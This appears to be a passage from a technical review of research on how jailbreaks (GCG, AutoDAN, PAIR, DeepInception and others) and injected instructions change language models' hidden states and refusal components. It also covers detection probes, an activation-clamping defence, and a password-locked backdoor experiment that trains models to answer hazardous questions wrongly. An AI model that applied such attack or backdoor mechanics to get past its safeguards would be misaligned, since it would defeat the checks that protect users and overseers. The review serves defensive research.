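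Lin and colleagues then projected 100 harmful requests onto the same plane, before and after three attacks: GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. They used the final layer's state at the last token of the input text. With $c_a$ and $c_r$ as the centres of the harmless and harmful anchors in the plane, they defined the acceptance direction as

$$\mathbf{e}_a=\frac{c_a-c_r}{\lVert c_a-c_r\rVert}$$

The table gives the distance that remained to the harmless centre along this direction. In Llama-2 7B, the two centres are 90.5 apart.

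| Model | Attack | Before attack | Failed | Successful | Successes per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | GCG | 85.0 | 72.6 | 45.5 | 40 |
| Llama-2 7B | AutoDAN | 85.0 | 74.9 | 46.1 | 11 |
| Llama-2 7B | PAIR | 85.0 | 37.5 | 28.9 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | GCG | 54.4 | 41.7 | 39.4 | 60 |
| Gemma 7B | PAIR | 71.5 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 36 |
| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 14.5 | 39.0 | 31.7 | 99 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that successful attacks move prompts further towards the harmless anchors than failed ones do. The Llama results support this, although the gap is small for GCG on Llama 3 and some groups are very small (AutoDAN, for example, succeeded only once on Llama 3). In the Vicuna results, however, which appear only in the appendix, GCG moved prompts away from the harmless centre and still succeeded 99 times out of 100.

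A prompt's position is also a poor predictor of success when different attacks are compared. In Llama-2 7B, failed PAIR prompts were closer to the harmless centre than successful GCG prompts. Even within one attack, the gap between failed and successful prompts depends on when the search stops. Lin and colleagues normally ended each GCG search at its first success. When they let the searches continue, the gap in Llama-2 7B shrank from 27 to 13.

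They also changed the searches to favour this movement, to test whether it helps attacks. GCG's success rate on Llama-2 7B rose from 41% to 69%, which suggests that the movement matters. AutoDAN's success rate rose only two points on that model and fell from 60% to 46% on Gemma. The failed GCG prompts from the altered search were at a distance of only 32.6 from the harmless centre, closer than the successful prompts from the ordinary search. In some failures, the added text had changed the subject, and the model answered a different question. A prompt can therefore approach the harmless cluster because it has become harmless.

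*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports almost the opposite for the same model. In its PCA plots of Llama-2 7B, successful jailbreaks lie between the two clusters at first and fully inside the harmful region by layer 15. Both results could be correct, since Lin and colleagues used the final layer. However, the 2026 paper also describes some points in the successful group as failed attacks because they stayed near the harmless cluster, so it is unclear which prompts the plots contain.

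### A boundary around the harmful states

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) attribute such contradictions to small samples. They recorded last-token hidden states in Vicuna 7B for 32,507 prompts, of which 20,000 were benign, 8,556 were harmful and 3,951 were attacked using seven methods.

They first repeated earlier analyses with more data. With 100 prompts of each type, as in *JailbreakLens* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a straight line in the PCA plot of layer 0 separated harmful from benign prompts, and most attacked prompts fell on the benign side. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts, the line no longer separated the two groups, and about half the attacked prompts lay with the harmful ones. In layer 27, attacked prompts overlapped with benign ones in a sample of 60 per type but were separate from both harmful and benign ones in a sample of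 500.

These reruns are a good reason to distrust plots made from few prompts. But adding prompts also changes the PCA axes, so part of the difference may come from the projection. Gao and colleagues also conclude that harmful and benign states are not linearly separable in most layers, but overlap in two dimensions cannot establish this, as the toy example shows.

Gao and colleagues made their main plots with multidimensional scaling, which arranges points in a plane so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. The harmful prompts formed a compact cluster, and the attacked prompts mostly lay outside it. The researchers therefore propose that the harmful states lie inside a closed "safety boundary", and that an attack succeeds by moving a prompt's state out of this region in any direction, rather than across a line towards the harmless side.

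They estimated the boundary in two ways. One was to push the states of harmful prompts a distance $r$ in a random direction $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ and count the refusals:

$$h' = h + r\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}$$

The boundary is the distance at which the refusal rate falls fastest. If the rate is 99%, 97%, 55% and 45% at distances of 0, 10, 20 and 30, the boundary lies between 10 and 20. In Vicuna, the boundary was also between 10 and 20 in layer 0, and it was at greater distances in deeper layers.

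This test probably measures the effect of noise more than the effect of attacks. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random step of length 20 typically moves the state only about 0.3 (20/√4,096) along any particular direction, including the refusal direction. Gao and colleagues counted refusals by matching stock phrases, so a garbled reply without such a phrase would count as a breach. The boundary between refusal and compliance is also irregular. In their example, the model refused a request at a distance of 5, complied at 30, refused again at 80 and complied at 100. The growth with depth may be partly because hidden states tend to get longer in later layers.

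The other estimate is a ball around the mean of the harmful states, just large enough to contain 80% of them. With centre $c$ and radius $R$, the inclusion ratio of a set $A$ of attacked states is

$$\rho=\frac{\big|\{h\in A:\lVert h-c\rVert\le R\}\big|}{|A|}$$

If 3 of 10 attacked states lie within the ball, the ratio is 0.3. The ratio stayed below 0.4 for the attacks that Gao and colleagues plotted. They found that attacked prompts leave the harmful region in the lowest layers and shift most in the low and middle layers. In deep layers, the attacked prompts moved closer together and partly overlapped with the harmful region again.

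Unlike a probe, the ball allows a state to belong to neither class. But the analysis has no control in which harmless filler is added to harmful requests, and that might push them out of the ball as well. This is a particular concern in the lowest layers, where the model has done little processing and differences in length and format may account for much of the distance.

The plots may also include attacks that failed. Gao and colleagues describe the attacked prompts as successful, but a later table gives refusal rates without any defence of 82% for AdvPrompter, the largest group, and 87.5% for GCG with a shared suffix. The percentages fit the group sizes exactly (273 of 312 for the shared suffix), so the table and the plots probably use the same prompts. If so, the model still refused many attacked prompts that had left the harmful region.

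### Holding states inside the boundary

To test the boundary, Gao and colleagues built a defence that limits extreme values. It replaces each coordinate $x$ of a state with

$$x'=\alpha\tanh\big(\beta(x-\mu)\big)+\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the layer's mean coordinate value and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength. With $\mu$ = 0, $\alpha$ = 2 and $\beta$ = 0.5, a coordinate of 0.5 hardly changes (0.49), while a coordinate of 6 shrinks to 1.99. An automatic search chose the layers and strengths that restored the most refusals with the fewest edited layers.

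The edit put every attacked state inside the ball. The table gives the refusal rates for 50 harmful requests.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B, unedited | Vicuna 7B, edited | Llama-2 7B, unedited | Llama-2 7B, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 6% | 44% | 98% | 100% |
| PAIR | 30% | 76% | 72% | 92% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 58% | 74% | 100% |

The abstract reports an average of over 98%. The average across the four attacks is 98% on Llama-2 but about 70% on Vicuna. In a larger test on Vicuna, the average was 86.5% even with unattacked prompts included, and the model refused only 21% of AutoDAN prompts. All the AutoDAN states were inside the ball by then, so being inside it is not enough to make Vicuna refuse.

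The edit restores many refusals and barely changes the quality of ordinary answers. But its formula uses one mean for the whole layer and treats all coordinates alike, so it limits outliers in general without identifying which directions represent harm. It may work because it dampens unusual states, regardless of the harmful region's shape.

Gao and colleagues also cite the layers the search selected, such as 5 and 12 in Vicuna 7B and 2 and 12 in Llama-2, as evidence that low and middle layers are the most vulnerable. However, they started the search with layers 2 and 12 switched on, so the selection of layers in that range is not independent evidence.

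### Probe readings for seven attacks

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026), a successor to *JailbreakLens*, used probes instead of plots. It tested Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B against seven attacks: GCG; AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, which evolve readable templates; PAIR; DeepInception, which nests the request in layers of fiction; ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and embeds it in a task such as filling in a table; and CodeChameleon, which encrypts it inside a programming problem. Success rates ranged from 22% to 45% on the Llama models and from 43% to 68% on the Vicuna models.

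He and colleagues had GPT-4 turn each of 200 harmful requests into a similar safe one, for example by changing "steal" to "protect". They trained linear, cluster and PCA probes on 70% of the pairs and tested them on the rest. In Llama-2 7B, all three approached 99% accuracy from about layer 10.

He and colleagues take the agreement between the three probes as confirmation that the separation is not an artefact of any one probe. But some agreement is expected, because all three look for a single direction in the same matched prompts. Changing a few words can also leave trigger words that a probe can use as clues, and *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious input rely heavily on such surface patterns.

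He and colleagues then multiplied each probe's direction by the matrix that converts final states into token scores, a technique known as the logit lens. For the cluster and PCA probes, the safe end of the direction produced words of compliance, such as "Sure" and "certain", and the harmful end produced words of refusal, such as "cannot" and "Sorry". They call the probe reading "harmfulness perception", but at the last token it may reflect how the model is about to reply, which is a separate signal from whether the model represents the prompt as harmful.

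The probes classify most attacked prompts as safe in the first ten or so layers, but this is weak evidence because they only become accurate around layer 10. The attacks differ more in the last ten layers. In Llama-2 7B, the probes classified ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception prompts as safe throughout, placed GPTFuzz prompts near the border, and classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful by the end.

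The three attacks that the probes classify as safe also change the prompt's form the most. Testing harmless requests in the same story or code formats would have shown whether the probes were responding to the format. Attacks can also succeed without being classified as safe, as AutoDAN did on 23% of requests and PAIR on 30%. He et al. acknowledge that some successful prompts stay close to the harmful cluster.

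### The refusal and affirmation heads

To look for causes, He and colleagues scored every attention head and feed-forward block by how much its output favours a refusal word over a compliant one. For a component with output $F_c(x)$, the refusal score is

$$rs=F_c(x)^{\top}\mathbf{u}_{\text{Sorry}}-F_c(x)^{\top}\mathbf{u}_{\text{Sure}}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is the vector that converts a state into a word's score. The two words come from the probe's direction and differ between models. He and colleagues sorted the components by score and kept those above the largest gap. With scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, only the last would qualify.

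In Llama-2 7B, head 14 in layer 21 contributed most to refusal on harmful requests, and head 4 in layer 26 contributed most to compliance on safe ones. The same two heads stood out in Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned Llama model. These contribution scores cover only a head's direct output, so they largely miss earlier heads that act through later ones. They also do not show what would happen if a head were removed.

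The next table shows how active the two heads were in Llama-2 7B. He et al. scaled each head's activity so that 1 is its average on the prompts that normally activate it. The "difference" column is the affirmation head's value minus the refusal head's.

| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head | Difference | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.08 | – |
| Harmful, no attack | −0.02 | 1.00 | −1.02 | 0% |
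| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 36% |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 41% |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 37% |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 24% |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 30% |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 | −0.21 | 26% |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 | −0.74 | 23% |

He and colleagues conclude that every attack suppresses the refusal components and strengthens the affirmation components, but their table supports only the second claim. The refusal head stayed at 0.9997 of its normal level with both GCG suffixes and PAIR. (The text also gives 0.9997 for DeepInception and calls it complete suppression, but this is a misprint for the table's 0.0997.) Across all five models and seven attacks, the refusal head stayed within 5% of its normal level in 8 of 35 cases, four of them in Vicuna 7B. The affirmation components strengthened in every case, although the increase was sometimes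 negligible, as with AutoDAN in Llama-2 7B.

GCG therefore seems to work differently here from the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied in Qwen 1.8B Chat, where the main refusal heads wrote much less. In Llama-2 7B, the suffix leaves this refusal head active and adds a strong push towards compliance. This fits an example that He and colleagues decoded with the logit lens, in which "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the five most likely words for a GCG prompt. The affirmative words became much more likely in the last layers.

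However, a single head is limited evidence, because other refusal heads may have weakened. It is also unclear whether the averages include failed prompts. GCG failed on 76% of requests to this model, and it would not be surprising if the refusal head were active in those cases.

### Two internal measures that rise together

He and colleagues next compared the probes with the heads. For each attacked prompt $x$, they took the probability that the probe assigned to "safe" and the activation shift

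$$\Delta A=\big[S_+(x)-S_+(X_+)\big]+\big[S_-(X_-)-S_-(x)\big]$$

Here $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the activations of the affirmation and refusal components, and $X_+$ and $X_-$ are the sets of safe and harmful prompts used to set the normal levels. Because both normal levels are scaled to 1, the shift is the difference in the table.

The correlation between the two measures was 0.79 in Llama-2 7B, 0.77 in Llama-2 13B, 0.67 in Llama 3 8B, 0.64 in Vicuna 7B and 0.72 in Vicuna 13B, so one measure accounts for 41% to 62% of the variation in the other.

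The method itself produces some of the correlation. The words used to score the heads come from the probe's direction, and the heads write into the residual stream, so a probe in a later layer partly reads their output. The correlation is therefore a useful check that the two measurements agree, but weaker evidence that changes in these heads cause the change in the probe reading.

More importantly, both are internal measures, not measures of attack success. In Llama-2 7B, the three attacks with the largest shifts are also the most successful, but in Vicuna 7B the three most successful attacks have the lowest shifts. These are CodeChameleon, GCG and GPTFuzz, with success rates of 68%, 66% and 58% and shifts between −0.53 and −0.39. Seven averages per model are too few for a firm conclusion, but they are enough to show that a correlation of 0.64 between the internal measures is little evidence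 of which attacks work.

### Replies that refuse first and then comply

Some attacked prompts produced a direct answer, while others produced a refusal, then a "however", then the harmful content. He et al. marked the two kinds on their plots of probe reading against activation shift. At the same activation shift, the probe readings were much less safe for prompts that led to an initial refusal than for those that led to a direct answer.

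This makes sense if the probe mainly detects how the reply will begin. In that case, a probe that classifies the prompt as harmful before the reply starts can correctly predict the opening apology but not the harmful answer that follows.

After each new token, He and colleagues applied the probe to its state and measured the two heads again. With a safe prompt, the affirmation head stayed active and the probe reading stayed on the compliant side throughout. With a plain harmful prompt, the refusal head was strongly active over the first tokens and the affirmation head was suppressed.

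A DeepInception prompt produced almost the same curves as the safe prompt. An AutoDAN prompt began like the harmful prompt, with an active refusal head, negative probe readings and an apology. After a few tokens, the refusal head became less active, the readings stopped being negative, and the model began to answer the request.

The curves show when refusal fades but not why. He and colleagues trained the probe on the final tokens of prompts, so a negative reading in the middle of an apology may partly reflect its wording. The paper also shows only one prompt for each attack, all in Llama-2 7B, so it doesn't establish how often refusal fades this way.

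## The shape of many hidden states at once: activation differences and persistent homology

Harmful and harmless clusters are of little use for studying injected instructions, because an injected instruction may be harmless. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) instead recorded the hidden state after the model had read only the user's task and again after it had also read a document, then trained a probe on the difference. Fay later co-led a study that used the same data to examine how injected instructions change the shape of a whole point cloud, a set of hidden states with one point per prompt.

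### The state before and after a document

Abdelnabi and colleagues call the failure "task drift": the model departs from the user's task because of something in the text it is processing. Their method, TaskTracker, computes

$$\Delta^{(l)} = h^{(l)}\big(T(x_{\mathrm{task}}+x_{\mathrm{doc}})\big) - h^{(l)}\big(T(x_{\mathrm{task}})\big)$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the last-token state at layer $l$. $T$ wraps the input in a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out.

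Any added text changes the hidden state, even a clean document, so the probe has to learn which part of the change indicates an instruction.

To train the probe, the researchers paired passages from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia text, with a question or a general task such as summarising. They made a poisoned version of each prompt by inserting a second task at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, usually after a sentence urging the model to follow it. The training set had 418,110 prompts of each type, clean and poisoned, and the test set had 31,134 of each. The injected tasks in the test set were programming problems, harmful questions and jailbreak prompts, three kinds absent from the training set.

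They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random poisoned prompt a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. In all six models, which had between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters, the AUC was at least 0.99 at the best layer but only 0.62 to 0.83 at the first layer tested. In Llama 3 70B, it peaked at 0.994 and fell to 0.933 by the last layer.

A probe trained on 5% of this data still reached 0.9986, so the method does not seem to need all of it. The method does not depend on the template either, since a probe on Mistral 7B reached 0.999 without it. A private test set with much longer documents, code and synthetic emails was harder. The probe for Phi-3 14B scored 0.934 on that set, and 0.989 after retraining on similar data.

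A probe might detect only that the topic changes abruptly, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested texts that contained the same question in two forms. The poisoned text told the model to answer the question, while the clean text mentioned it as something the reader might be wondering about and then answered it. In Phi-3 3.8B, the AUC was about 0.6 in the two earliest layers tested and at least 0.989 in the three later ones. This is good evidence that the later layers distinguish an instruction to answer a question from a mention of it, although the clean text also differed by containing the answer.

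Subtracting an earlier state may not be necessary. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on single states from eight newer models (the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters) acting as agents with tools. On attacks, tasks and system prompts that the probes had not seen, the probe at the best layer of each model reached an AUC of 0.934 to 0.979.

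### What the labels record

In the TaskTracker data, "poisoned" means that the document contains an injected task, whether or not the model carried it out. To see whether this matters, Abdelnabi and colleagues generated replies to the poisoned prompts and had GPT-4 sort them by whether the model had carried out the task, refused it or overlooked it. They compared the three groups using a second detector, a small network trained to place a prompt's state close to the state for its task if the document is clean, and far from it if the document is poisoned. The average distance between the two states was similar in all three groups.

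Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because detecting an instruction is easier than predicting whether the model will follow it. That is reasonable for someone using the detector, but it also means that a large difference between the two states is poor evidence that an attack has worked.

Another of their experiments seems to point the other way. They had Mixtral 8x7B summarise 1,000 real chatbot conversations, which are full of instructions that the model should not follow. The average distance was 1.15 when they told the model only that the text was a conversation, and 0.54 when they strongly forbade it to follow anything in the text. Ordinary clean prompts averaged 0.55. The researchers suggest that the distance reflects which instructions the model is likely to follow. However, they use the template to ask the model what it is about to do, and the stronger wording changes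 the correct answer, so the comparison with GPT-4's verdicts is more direct.

Dong and colleagues also base their labels on whether the agent was exposed to an injection, regardless of whether the attack succeeded. They used a language model to rewrite injections repeatedly and kept versions that succeeded against the agent. Their probe for Qwen 3 8B detected these injections with an AUC of 0.999, so the hidden states can contain a clear sign of an injection even when the agent obeys it.

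In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) scored successful and failed injections separately against the same 1,000 benign prompts. A probe trained to detect the presence of an injection did much better on the failed injections than on the successful ones.

| Model | Detector | AUC, successful injections | AUC, failed injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Presence probe | 0.637 | 0.898 |
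| Qwen 3.6 35B | Attention to the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Presence probe | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Attention to the user's task | 0.887 | 0.636 |

A blatant injection may be easy for a probe to detect and easy for the model to reject. The attention measure, which rises as attention moves away from the user's task, shows the opposite pattern. Gupta and Tembey found the same difference in both models. They did not test TaskTracker, but their result is a good reason not to treat a high detection score as a sign of a successful attack.

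### Components, loops and barcodes

Persistent homology is a method from topology that describes how a set of points is arranged at every scale. It places a ball around each point and grows all the balls together, so that they always share the same diameter $\varepsilon$. It links two points when their balls touch, which happens when $\varepsilon$ equals the distance between the points. Points connected by links, directly or through other points, form a component.

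At $\varepsilon = 0$, every point is its own component. If four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 6, the first two merge at $\varepsilon = 1$, the point at 3 joins them at $\varepsilon = 2$, and the point at 6 joins at $\varepsilon = 3$. Each merger ends one component, so the "deaths" are at 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2. The remaining component never dies, and the average leaves it out. If the points are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 instead, all three deaths are at 1, so the mean is 1. A higher mean death therefore indicates wider gaps between neighbouring points or groups of points.

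In two or more dimensions, the links can also enclose a hole. If four points lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sides appear at $\varepsilon = 1$ and form a loop. The method fills in a triangle once all three of its corners are linked. This happens when the diagonals appear, at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and the hole closes. The loop is born at 1 and dies at 1.41, so its lifetime, or persistence, is 0.41. In a barcode, each component or loop is a bar that runs from its birth to its death.

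One common summary of a barcode is its persistent entropy. With $\ell_i$ as the length of bar $i$,

$$E=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\ell_i}{\sum_j \ell_j}$$

Entropy is high when many bars have similar lengths and low when a few long ones dominate. The component bars of lengths 1, 2 and 3 have an entropy of 1.01, compared with 1.10 for three bars of equal length.

The barcode depends only on the distances between points. If an attack moved every state by the same vector, the barcode would not change, whereas a difference in means would capture the whole movement. Persistent homology and measures such as the refusal direction therefore each capture something the other misses. Interpretation also depends on scale, because doubling all the distances in a cloud doubles every birth, death and lifetime but leaves the number of loops and the entropy unchanged.

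### Clean and poisoned clouds

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied this method to the TaskTracker test set in the same six models. Computing the barcode of all 31,134 states in a class would have required too much computation, so they drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 clean states and 64 of 4,096 poisoned states at each of five layers, and computed a barcode for each.

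They reduced each barcode to 41 numbers. Thirty-five are the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and quartiles of five quantities: the deaths of components, and the births, deaths, lifetimes and birth-to-death ratios of loops. The other six are the number of bars, their total length and their entropy, calculated separately for components and loops. Many of the 41 were strongly correlated, so they discarded the redundant ones before training classifiers. In Mistral 7B, this left four to nine numbers per layer, and the mean death of components was the most informative at every layer.

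The next table shows how the loops of poisoned clouds differed from those of clean clouds. Positive numbers mean the poisoned value was higher.

| Model | Layer | Mean birth of loops | Mean lifetime | Number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | −0.0004 | 0.0000 | −4 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | +0.24 | +0.005 | −155 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | +14.7 | +0.32 | −166 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | +0.0005 | +0.0001 | −87 |
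| Llama 3 8B | 16 | +0.32 | +0.008 | −18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | +18.3 | +0.59 | −192 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 1 | −0.001 | +0.0002 | −4 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 16 | +1.8 | +0.05 | −49 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 32 | +1.0 | +0.04 | +136 |

Fay and colleagues describe a common signature of poisoned clouds: components merge later, and loops are fewer, form later and last longer. Components merged later in all six models, but the loop patterns had exceptions. Phi-3 3.8B had more loops at layer 32, Mixtral's loops at that layer were shorter-lived, and the number of loops in Llama 3 70B showed no consistent trend across layers. Birth and death values grow so much between layers partly because hidden-state vectors tend to get longer, so only comparisons within a layer are meaningful.

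### Dispersion and compression

The paper describes poisoned states as "more dispersed" and also says that attacks cause "topological compression". These claims are compatible because dispersion refers to distances, while compression refers to the barcode and not to the size of the cloud. The barcode becomes simpler because it has fewer loops and the longest ones account for more of the total length.

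Both can happen together. For example, one set of 12 points might form a three-by-four grid, spaced 1 apart, while another set of 12 is spaced evenly around a ring, each point 3 from its neighbours.

| | Grid | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Mean death of components | 1 | 3 |
| Number of loops | 6 | 1 |
| Birth of each loop | 1 | 3 |
| Death of each loop | 1.41 | 10.0 |
| Entropy of the loops | 1.79 | 0 |

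The ring's points are further apart, so it is more dispersed, but its barcode is simpler. Fay and colleagues interpret the poisoned clouds as shifted in this direction, from many small loops towards fewer large ones.

The real differences are less striking. At layer 32 in Mistral, the loops in poisoned clouds formed 14.7 later on average but lasted only 0.32 longer. Some of the increase in lifetimes may simply reflect a larger cloud, since stretching a cloud lengthens every bar. The fall in the number of loops is better evidence of a change in shape, because stretching alone cannot cause it.

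### Classifying a subsample and classifying a prompt

A logistic regression on the barcode numbers perfectly distinguished clean from poisoned subsamples in every model and at every layer tested. For comparison, the table gives the accuracy of three linear classifiers that Fay and colleagues trained on the hidden states of 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts in Mistral 7B.

| Layer | Linear discriminant | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Barcode numbers |
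|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 16, 24 and 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They conclude that the barcodes generally perform better, especially in early layers. But the linear classifiers label one prompt at a time, while the barcode classifier has the much easier task of labeling a set of 4,096 prompts that are all clean or all poisoned. Suppose some property of the states averages a tenth of a standard deviation higher in poisoned prompts. A threshold on that property would classify single prompts correctly only 52% of the time. The average over 4,096 prompts has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the same threshold would classify whole sets correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

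The subsamples also overlap. Drawing 64 sets of 4,096 from 31,134 prompts uses each prompt about eight times, so if the draws are random, almost every prompt in a test subsample would also appear in a training subsample. Perfect accuracy shows that these two collections of prompts have reliably different shapes, but not that the difference would recur in new collections. A detector would also usually have to judge a single prompt, which does not form a cloud of points. Fay and colleagues say that their main interest is in explaining how the states differ, and that the barcodes complement linear methods. The barcodes are more useful for explaining these differences than for detecting adversarial prompts.

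### Different texts in the two clouds

The clean and poisoned clouds also come from different texts. According to the appendix of *Get my drift?*, the clean test prompts used passages from HotPotQA, a collection of questions that usually require reading several paragraphs, while most of the poisoned ones used passages from SQuAD, though a summary table in the main text is less clear about this. Abdelnabi and colleagues included the longer HotPotQA passages to check that their probe was not just detecting length. The difference in sources matters little for their probe, because all its training passages came from SQuAD. But Fay and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on subsamples of this test set, so a difference between HotPotQA and SQuAD could be enough to separate the clouds.

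It is hard to predict which way this would affect the barcodes. The poisoned test passages come from a part of SQuAD that has only 1,204 passages, so many poisoned prompts share a passage, which should bring their hidden states closer together.

The injected tasks probably have the opposite effect. They range from programming problems to harmful questions, so they add variation to the poisoned prompts. If clean states typically lie 3 apart and the injected tasks separate them by another 4 in a perpendicular direction, the distance becomes $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Any equally varied addition might make the components merge later, whether or not it contained an instruction. As a control, Fay and colleagues could have computed barcodes for both sets of texts from the test with two forms of the same question and checked whether the signature remained.

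Fay and colleagues tested a separate collection, which included attacks that participants in a public competition had designed to evade TaskTracker. For comparison, they had a language model write 100 clean counterparts. In Mistral 7B, the number of loops fell from 12 in the clean cloud to 4 in the attacked one. However, the number of component bars also fell, from 64 to 50, which suggests that the attacked cloud contained fewer distinct points, and a smaller cloud usually has fewer loops. The mean death of components fell from 55.4 to 51.7, contrary to the signature, although the median rose from 56.1 to 58.9. Fay and colleagues prefer the median because a few attacked states merged very early. Neither figure is strong evidence, because the clouds are so small and unequal in size.

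### Executed, refused and ignored injections

The main barcode analysis does not distinguish successful from failed injections. Fay and colleagues did so with a different measure, the local dispersion ratio. For each prompt, they took the difference between the states before and after the document, found its 30 nearest neighbours and applied PCA to them. If the variances along the principal components are $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, the ratio is

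$$\mathrm{LDR}=\frac{\sum_{j\ge 2}\lambda_j}{\lambda_1}$$

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. Variances of 4, 2 and 2 give a ratio of 1, while 8, 1 and 1 give 0.25. A high ratio means that the neighbours spread out in several directions, so it is loosely related to intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a cloud extends.

In the smaller Llama 3 model, the ratio in the middle layers was higher for executed and ignored injections than for clean prompts, and lower for refused ones. Fay and colleagues suggest that the model devotes extra capacity to working out the injected instructions. That might explain the result for executed injections, but it is an odd explanation for ignored ones, which had no visible effect on the reply. Because the ratio was higher for both, it appears to track refusal better than the success of an attack.

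### A backdoor with the opposite sign

Fay and colleagues argue that the signature is not specific to injected instructions, because they also found it after backdoor fine-tuning, which trains a model to change its behaviour when a secret trigger appears. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity unless the prompt contained a password. They then compared the "locked" state, without the password, to the unlocked one. They treat the locked state as the adversarial condition, although its prompts are ordinary questions and only the training was adversarial.

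The comparison is better controlled than the one for injections, since both conditions use the same questions and only the password differs. In Llama 3 8B, the results mostly fit the signature. Loops formed later in the locked state at all five layers, and there were fewer of them.

In Mistral, the births of loops fit the signature only at layers 1 and 8. From layer 16 onwards, loops formed earlier in the locked state, by 14.6 at layer 32. Injected instructions had an opposite effect of almost equal size, delaying loops by 14.7 at the same layer of the original model. The difference in the mean death of components also changed sign between layers. The locked state did have fewer loops at most layers, but the difference was negligible at layer 24.

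The classifier still distinguished locked from unlocked subsamples perfectly. This was possible because Fay and colleagues trained a new classifier for each model, layer and attack, and a new classifier can use a difference in either direction. Perfect accuracy in both experiments is therefore no evidence that the two attacks change the shape in the same way. Training a classifier on injections and testing it on the backdoored models would have been a more demanding test.

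### Loops between two layers

Fay and colleagues also used persistent homology in a way that applies to single prompts. They took the last-token state at two consecutive layers and paired up its coordinates. Coordinate $i$ becomes the point

$$\big(h_i^{(l)},\; h_i^{(l+1)}\big)$$

so a state with 4,096 coordinates gives 4,096 points in a plane. For example, if the state is (2, 1, 4) at one layer and (2.1, 0.8, 4.5) at the next, the points are (2, 2.1), (1, 0.8) and (4, 4.5). If a layer changed nothing, all the points would lie on the diagonal, and points on a straight line cannot form a loop. Loops can appear only when a layer changes different coordinates by different amounts.

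For 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts, they added up the lifetimes of all the loops. In Mistral 7B, the total was at first higher for clean prompts, but from about layer 12 it was higher for poisoned ones, a change they call a phase transition. In Llama 3 8B, the crossover came at around layer 15 or later. Phi-3 3.8B had no crossover, because the total for the original states stayed higher for clean prompts in every layer.

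The difference between clean and poisoned prompts remained after the researchers scaled each layer's values to the same mean and variance. It disappeared when they also shuffled the coordinates, so it depends on how particular coordinates change from one layer to the next. Little of it remained when they compared layers ten apart. These controls are useful, but the clean and poisoned texts still differed in content. The result also conflicts with the idea of compression in Mistral's deeper layers, where the poisoned prompts have more complex barcodes.

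Finally, Fay and colleagues propose a way to find the most informative layers without labels. Across pairs of consecutive layers in Mistral, the overall variance in total loop lifetime had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the size of the difference between clean and poisoned prompts. The correlation was 0.50 in Phi-3 and 0.93 in Llama 3 8B. Some correlation is inevitable, because the overall variance includes the difference between the groups. With two groups of equal size, an average variance of $\sigma^2$ within them and a difference $d$ between their means, it is

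$$V=\sigma^2+\frac{d^2}{4}$$

If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $d = 4$, the difference contributes 4 of the total variance of 5. But if only one prompt in a hundred is poisoned, which is probably closer to ordinary use, it contributes only about 0.16. The layers with the highest variance might then be the ones where ordinary prompts differ most from each other.

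## Intrinsic dimension, curvature and paths through the layers

A barcode describes the shape of thousands of prompts at once. A single prompt also forms a point cloud if each token's hidden state is treated as a point, and the state at any one token traces a path through the layers. Researchers have tried to detect adversarial prompts from the dimension of these clouds and the course of these paths, without first choosing a refusal direction.

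### Estimating dimension from distances

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a small region of a point cloud. Beads on a coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension of one, even though the coil extends through three dimensions, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate each bead.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate needs only the distances from each point $i$ to its nearest neighbour, $r_{i,1}$, and to its second-nearest, $r_{i,2}$. For $N$ points,

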